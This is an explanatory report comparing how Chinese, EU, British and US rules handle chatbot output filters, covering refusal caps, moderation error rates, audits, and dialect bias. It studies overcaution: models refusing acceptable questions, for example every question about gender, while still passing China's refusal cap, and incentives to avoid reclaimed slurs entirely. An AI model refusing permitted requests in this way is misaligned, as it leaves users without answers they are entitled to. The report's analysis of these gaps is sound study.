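None of the main rules in China, the European Union, Britain or the United States limits how often an output filter may wrongly block acceptable text. China comes closest, with a cap on how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. EU law requires online platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, but the rates published so far cover users' posts. Britain has accuracy standards for tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse material. The US government has a voluntary agreement with six AI companies, but the minimum standards under it are not due until January 2027.

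### China's question banks

China has the most detailed tests for chatbots. Most of the numbers used in these tests first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national standards committee TC260. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the registration of AI services that could influence public opinion, so companies registering those services have a strong reason to follow it.

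The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and a ninth covers any other discrimination. Sexual orientation could only fall under the ninth. The list has no separate entry for slurs or ordinary swearing, though it includes the promotion of obscenity. Several other entries are political, such as harming the national image.

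| What the company prepares | Minimum size | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, with at least 100 for each kind of discrimination | No pass mark |
| Questions likely to produce unsafe replies | 2,000, with at least 50 for each type of discrimination | At least 90% of replies to 1,000 random questions contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 20 for each type of discrimination | The model refuses at least 95% of 300 random questions |
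| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects | The model refuses at most 5% of 300 random questions |

Companies have to update the keywords every week and the questions every month.

Of the rules in these regimes, the cap in the last row comes closest to limiting wrong blocks. The 13 subjects include ethnicity, gender, age, occupation and health, so the test could expose a model that avoids any mention of a group. But the cap applies to all the questions together. If 20 of the 500 questions are about gender, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of those, and the cap allows 15 refusals. A model that refused every question about gender and nothing else would usually pass.

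The 90% mark has the same weakness. If the bank holds 50 questions for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, a model could give a discriminatory reply to every question on three kinds and still pass. It would average 75 bad replies in 1,000, and the standard allows 100.

### Chinese tests use filters without testing them

The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing, so it doesn't measure the effect of an output filter. The refusal test also concerns the model's behavior. A tester using the finished product might count a filter's block as a refusal, but the standard doesn't specify whether to do so. Under the current wording, a company could pass both tests and then release the product with a filter that blocks a tenth of all acceptable replies.

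The tests do use filters to measure the model's output. The tester checks one sample of 1,000 replies by hand and another with keywords and classifiers. (The 2024 version used separate samples for keywords and classifiers.) Neither version sets a minimum accuracy for the keywords or classifiers, so a word list that matched nothing would give the model a score of 100%. The manual check limits the effect of a poor filter, but using a better one still wouldn't improve a company's score on the automated check.

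The 2025 standard explicitly requires an output filter only for models that run on a user's own device. These models need a security module that reviews generated text with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and keeps logs. For other services, the standard requires filters on what users type. Under the 2024 version, companies were to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set the limit themselves and must announce it. If the input filter wrongly flags what a user types, the user could lose access without having broken any rule.

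Both versions also require companies to filter training data. When people check a random sample of 4,000 items, at least 96% must be clean, and when software checks a tenth of all the data, at least 98% must be clean. Neither version limits how much acceptable text the filter may remove, so a company could meet both thresholds with a word list as crude as the one that removed African American English from C4.

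The refusal thresholds are now less binding. In the 2024 version, the 95% and 5% thresholds were requirements in the main text. The 2025 standard puts them in an appendix marked "for reference", along with the sizes of the question banks. The 90% threshold is still in the main text, which otherwise requires only that the model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

Under the 2024 version, a company could assess itself or hire an outside body. A self-assessment needed signatures from the company's legal representative and from the people responsible for its safety and legal parts. The 2025 standard is written for companies, but regulators and outside evaluators can also use it as a reference. It requires a new in-house assessment after important model updates. The questions must cover every language the service supports. Dialects don't appear in the requirements, and companies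 don't have to report error rates separately for any group.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Council of the European Union's text of the Digital Services Act requires intermediary services, which include services that host or pass on other people's content, to report on their automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible rate of error. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), they must give the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals, with separate figures for each classifier. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also give the figures for each official EU language.

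The false-positive rate is listed only as an example of what companies may add. Companies should also describe, "where possible", how errors vary between groups "such as demographic categories". This could include bias against speakers of a dialect, but a company can omit the description by deciding that it isn't possible.

The first reports on the common template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports from eight social networks. The figures cover posts, images and videos that broke any rule, so they don't show how well the systems handle hateful language, and none measures chatbot replies.

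| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy even though its systems missed nearly half of the violations. This is possible when violations are rare, because correctly leaving millions of harmless posts alone outweighs the misses. If $\pi$ is the share of tested items that break the rules, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall, then

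$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi\left[(1-R) + \frac{R(1-P)}{P}\right]$$

Facebook's figures imply that at most about 1% of the items it tested broke its rules, while TikTok's imply about 96%. The two companies apparently tested their systems on very different mixtures of content, so their figures aren't comparable. If TikTok's three figures come from one set of items, its systems wrongly flagged at least 40% of the few acceptable ones, despite a precision of 97.6%. Snapchat's figures can't come from a single set, because $\pi$, the share of items that broke the rules, would have to be 1.45. They may be averages over several classifiers.

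Precision also doesn't measure whose posts are wrongly removed. If a platform removes 10,000 posts with a precision of 96%, it has wrongly removed 400, and the precision would be the same if all 400 were in one dialect.

Platforms varied in how they broke down their figures by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content. The study lists LinkedIn as reporting on 22 languages in one place and as reporting by country in another. Even a complete breakdown by language would combine all varieties of English.

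Other parts of the platforms' reporting also conflict. Platforms must publish reports and also send a record of each moderation decision to the Commission's public database. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, including removals, while the database held about 170,000. This discrepancy gives outsiders good reason to want the published error rates checked.

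### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It is the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the strictest duties (Slaughter and May, 2026, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*), so at the end of 2026 it hasn't had to publish a report or undergo an audit under them. The first report should be due around the start of March 2027.

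ChatGPT's duties under the Digital Services Act depend on whether it is classed as a search engine or a platform. Very large search engines must report twice a year, as the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act* confirms. But the duty to break error rates down by language applies only to very large platforms, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The Act's rules on internal appeals also apply only to platforms. Designation as a search engine therefore doesn't by itself give ChatGPT's users a right to appeal a blocked reply, or the public a right to know whether the filter works worse in Polish than in English.

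It is also unclear whether OpenAI must report on its output filter. The Act defines content moderation as dealing with illegal or prohibited information that a service's users provide. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's reply falls outside this definition because the model wrote it. The Commission could answer that a reply assembled from web pages passes on what other people wrote, but this argument is much weaker for a short story or a birthday message. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

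### European audits and researchers' access

The Act's annual audits could cover the output filter even if the reports don't. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for auditors, mentions chat functions based on language models. An auditor examining one must assess whether the company has dealt with the risks arising from its design and use. Under the Act, those risks include harm to freedom of expression and to non-discrimination, and a filter that often blocked a dialect could plausibly cause both.

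The auditor gets access to all the data needed for the audit, including personal data, and to test environments, staff and premises. The regulation also suggests tests that would suit a filter, such as independently recalculating a company's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, or trying to defeat it in live use. Auditors must justify the size of their samples. This level of access is close to what an auditor would need to measure wrong blocks in actual use.

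The audit's weakness is its criteria, which the auditor bases on benchmarks that the company already uses to monitor itself. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. If OpenAI tracked only the harmful replies that its filter missed, an auditor could find that the company met its benchmarks without counting any harmless replies that the filter wrongly blocked. An auditor who thought the benchmarks inadequate could say so, but the conclusion would still be "positive with comments".

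The independence rules are stricter than those for many audits. A firm that has tested a company's moderation systems for internal purposes, even occasionally, would have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's first audit report under these rules should be due around the start of 2028.

Researchers approved by national regulators can also request data from very large platforms and search engines to study the same risks. A researcher could in principle ask for a sample of blocked replies to compare dialects, but the company could object on grounds of privacy, security or trade secrets. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers have faced substantial barriers when using this right with social media platforms.

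### Britain's accreditation of detection tools

Britain's minimum standards of accuracy come closest to a certification scheme for filters, because they apply to the detection tool itself. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorism or child sexual abuse material. No filter for slurs or discriminatory language can be accredited, because the standards cover only those two kinds of content.

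The Act gives Ofcom this power over search engines and services where users share content with each other. Parliament didn't write it for a chatbot's private replies, but it can cover generated text or images that users post.

Developers test their own products, and Ofcom's draft scores the strength of their evidence without setting a maximum error rate. A developer with good evidence about differences between groups could therefore score highly for fairness even if those differences were large.

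### The White House accord

In the United States, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement created in September when the companies made commitments to President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the name doesn't limit the accord to future systems.

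It is still unknown whether the auditors will look at wrong blocks. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls, the procedures a company uses to manage its own risks, are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could confirm that a company has a filter, monitors it and investigates harmful replies that get through, without learning how often the filter blocks a harmless story. Auditors will probably look at wrong blocks only if the standards mention them.

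The accord places outside auditors in the companies that run some of the largest chatbots. If the standards required an error rate for output filters, those auditors would be well placed to measure it. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that disliked the requirement could withdraw.

### What none of these rules tests

| Regime | Covers language model output? | Which error it measures | Who tests | Dialects and groups |
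|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes, but before filtering | Unsafe replies, and refusals of acceptable questions | The company or an outside evaluator | Includes questions about groups, with no separate limits; no dialects |
| EU: published reports | Unsettled for a chatbot's own replies | Accuracy, precision and recall, with no limits | The company | By language for very large platforms; demographic groups "where possible" |
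| EU: annual audits | Yes, for chat functions on very large services | Depends on the company's benchmarks and the auditor's tests | An independent auditor that the company hires | Possible, but no set test |
| Britain: minimum standards of accuracy | Not designed for chatbot replies | Evidence on performance, with no maximum error rate in the draft | The developer, with an assessor scoring the evidence | Evidence on fairness; no limit on gaps |
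| United States: White House accord | Probably, but the standards aren't out | Not yet defined | Outside auditors that the companies hire | Not yet defined |

No regime requires anyone to test how many acceptable chatbot replies an output filter blocks. China's tests cover the model but not the filter, the EU's published figures so far describe social media, and Britain's standards are for other kinds of content. The EU's audits could include such a test but don't have to.

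No regime requires companies to compare how well a filter works on different dialects. The EU and Chinese rules treat languages as the smallest unit, so a filter could work well on standard English and badly on African American English without affecting any figure that a company must report.

Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech are also missing, and China's automated check could penalize them. If the keyword library contains a slur, the check may count every reply that includes it as unsafe, even one that quotes it in a history lesson or uses it in a friendly greeting. A company that wanted a higher score would then have a reason to train its model never to use the word.
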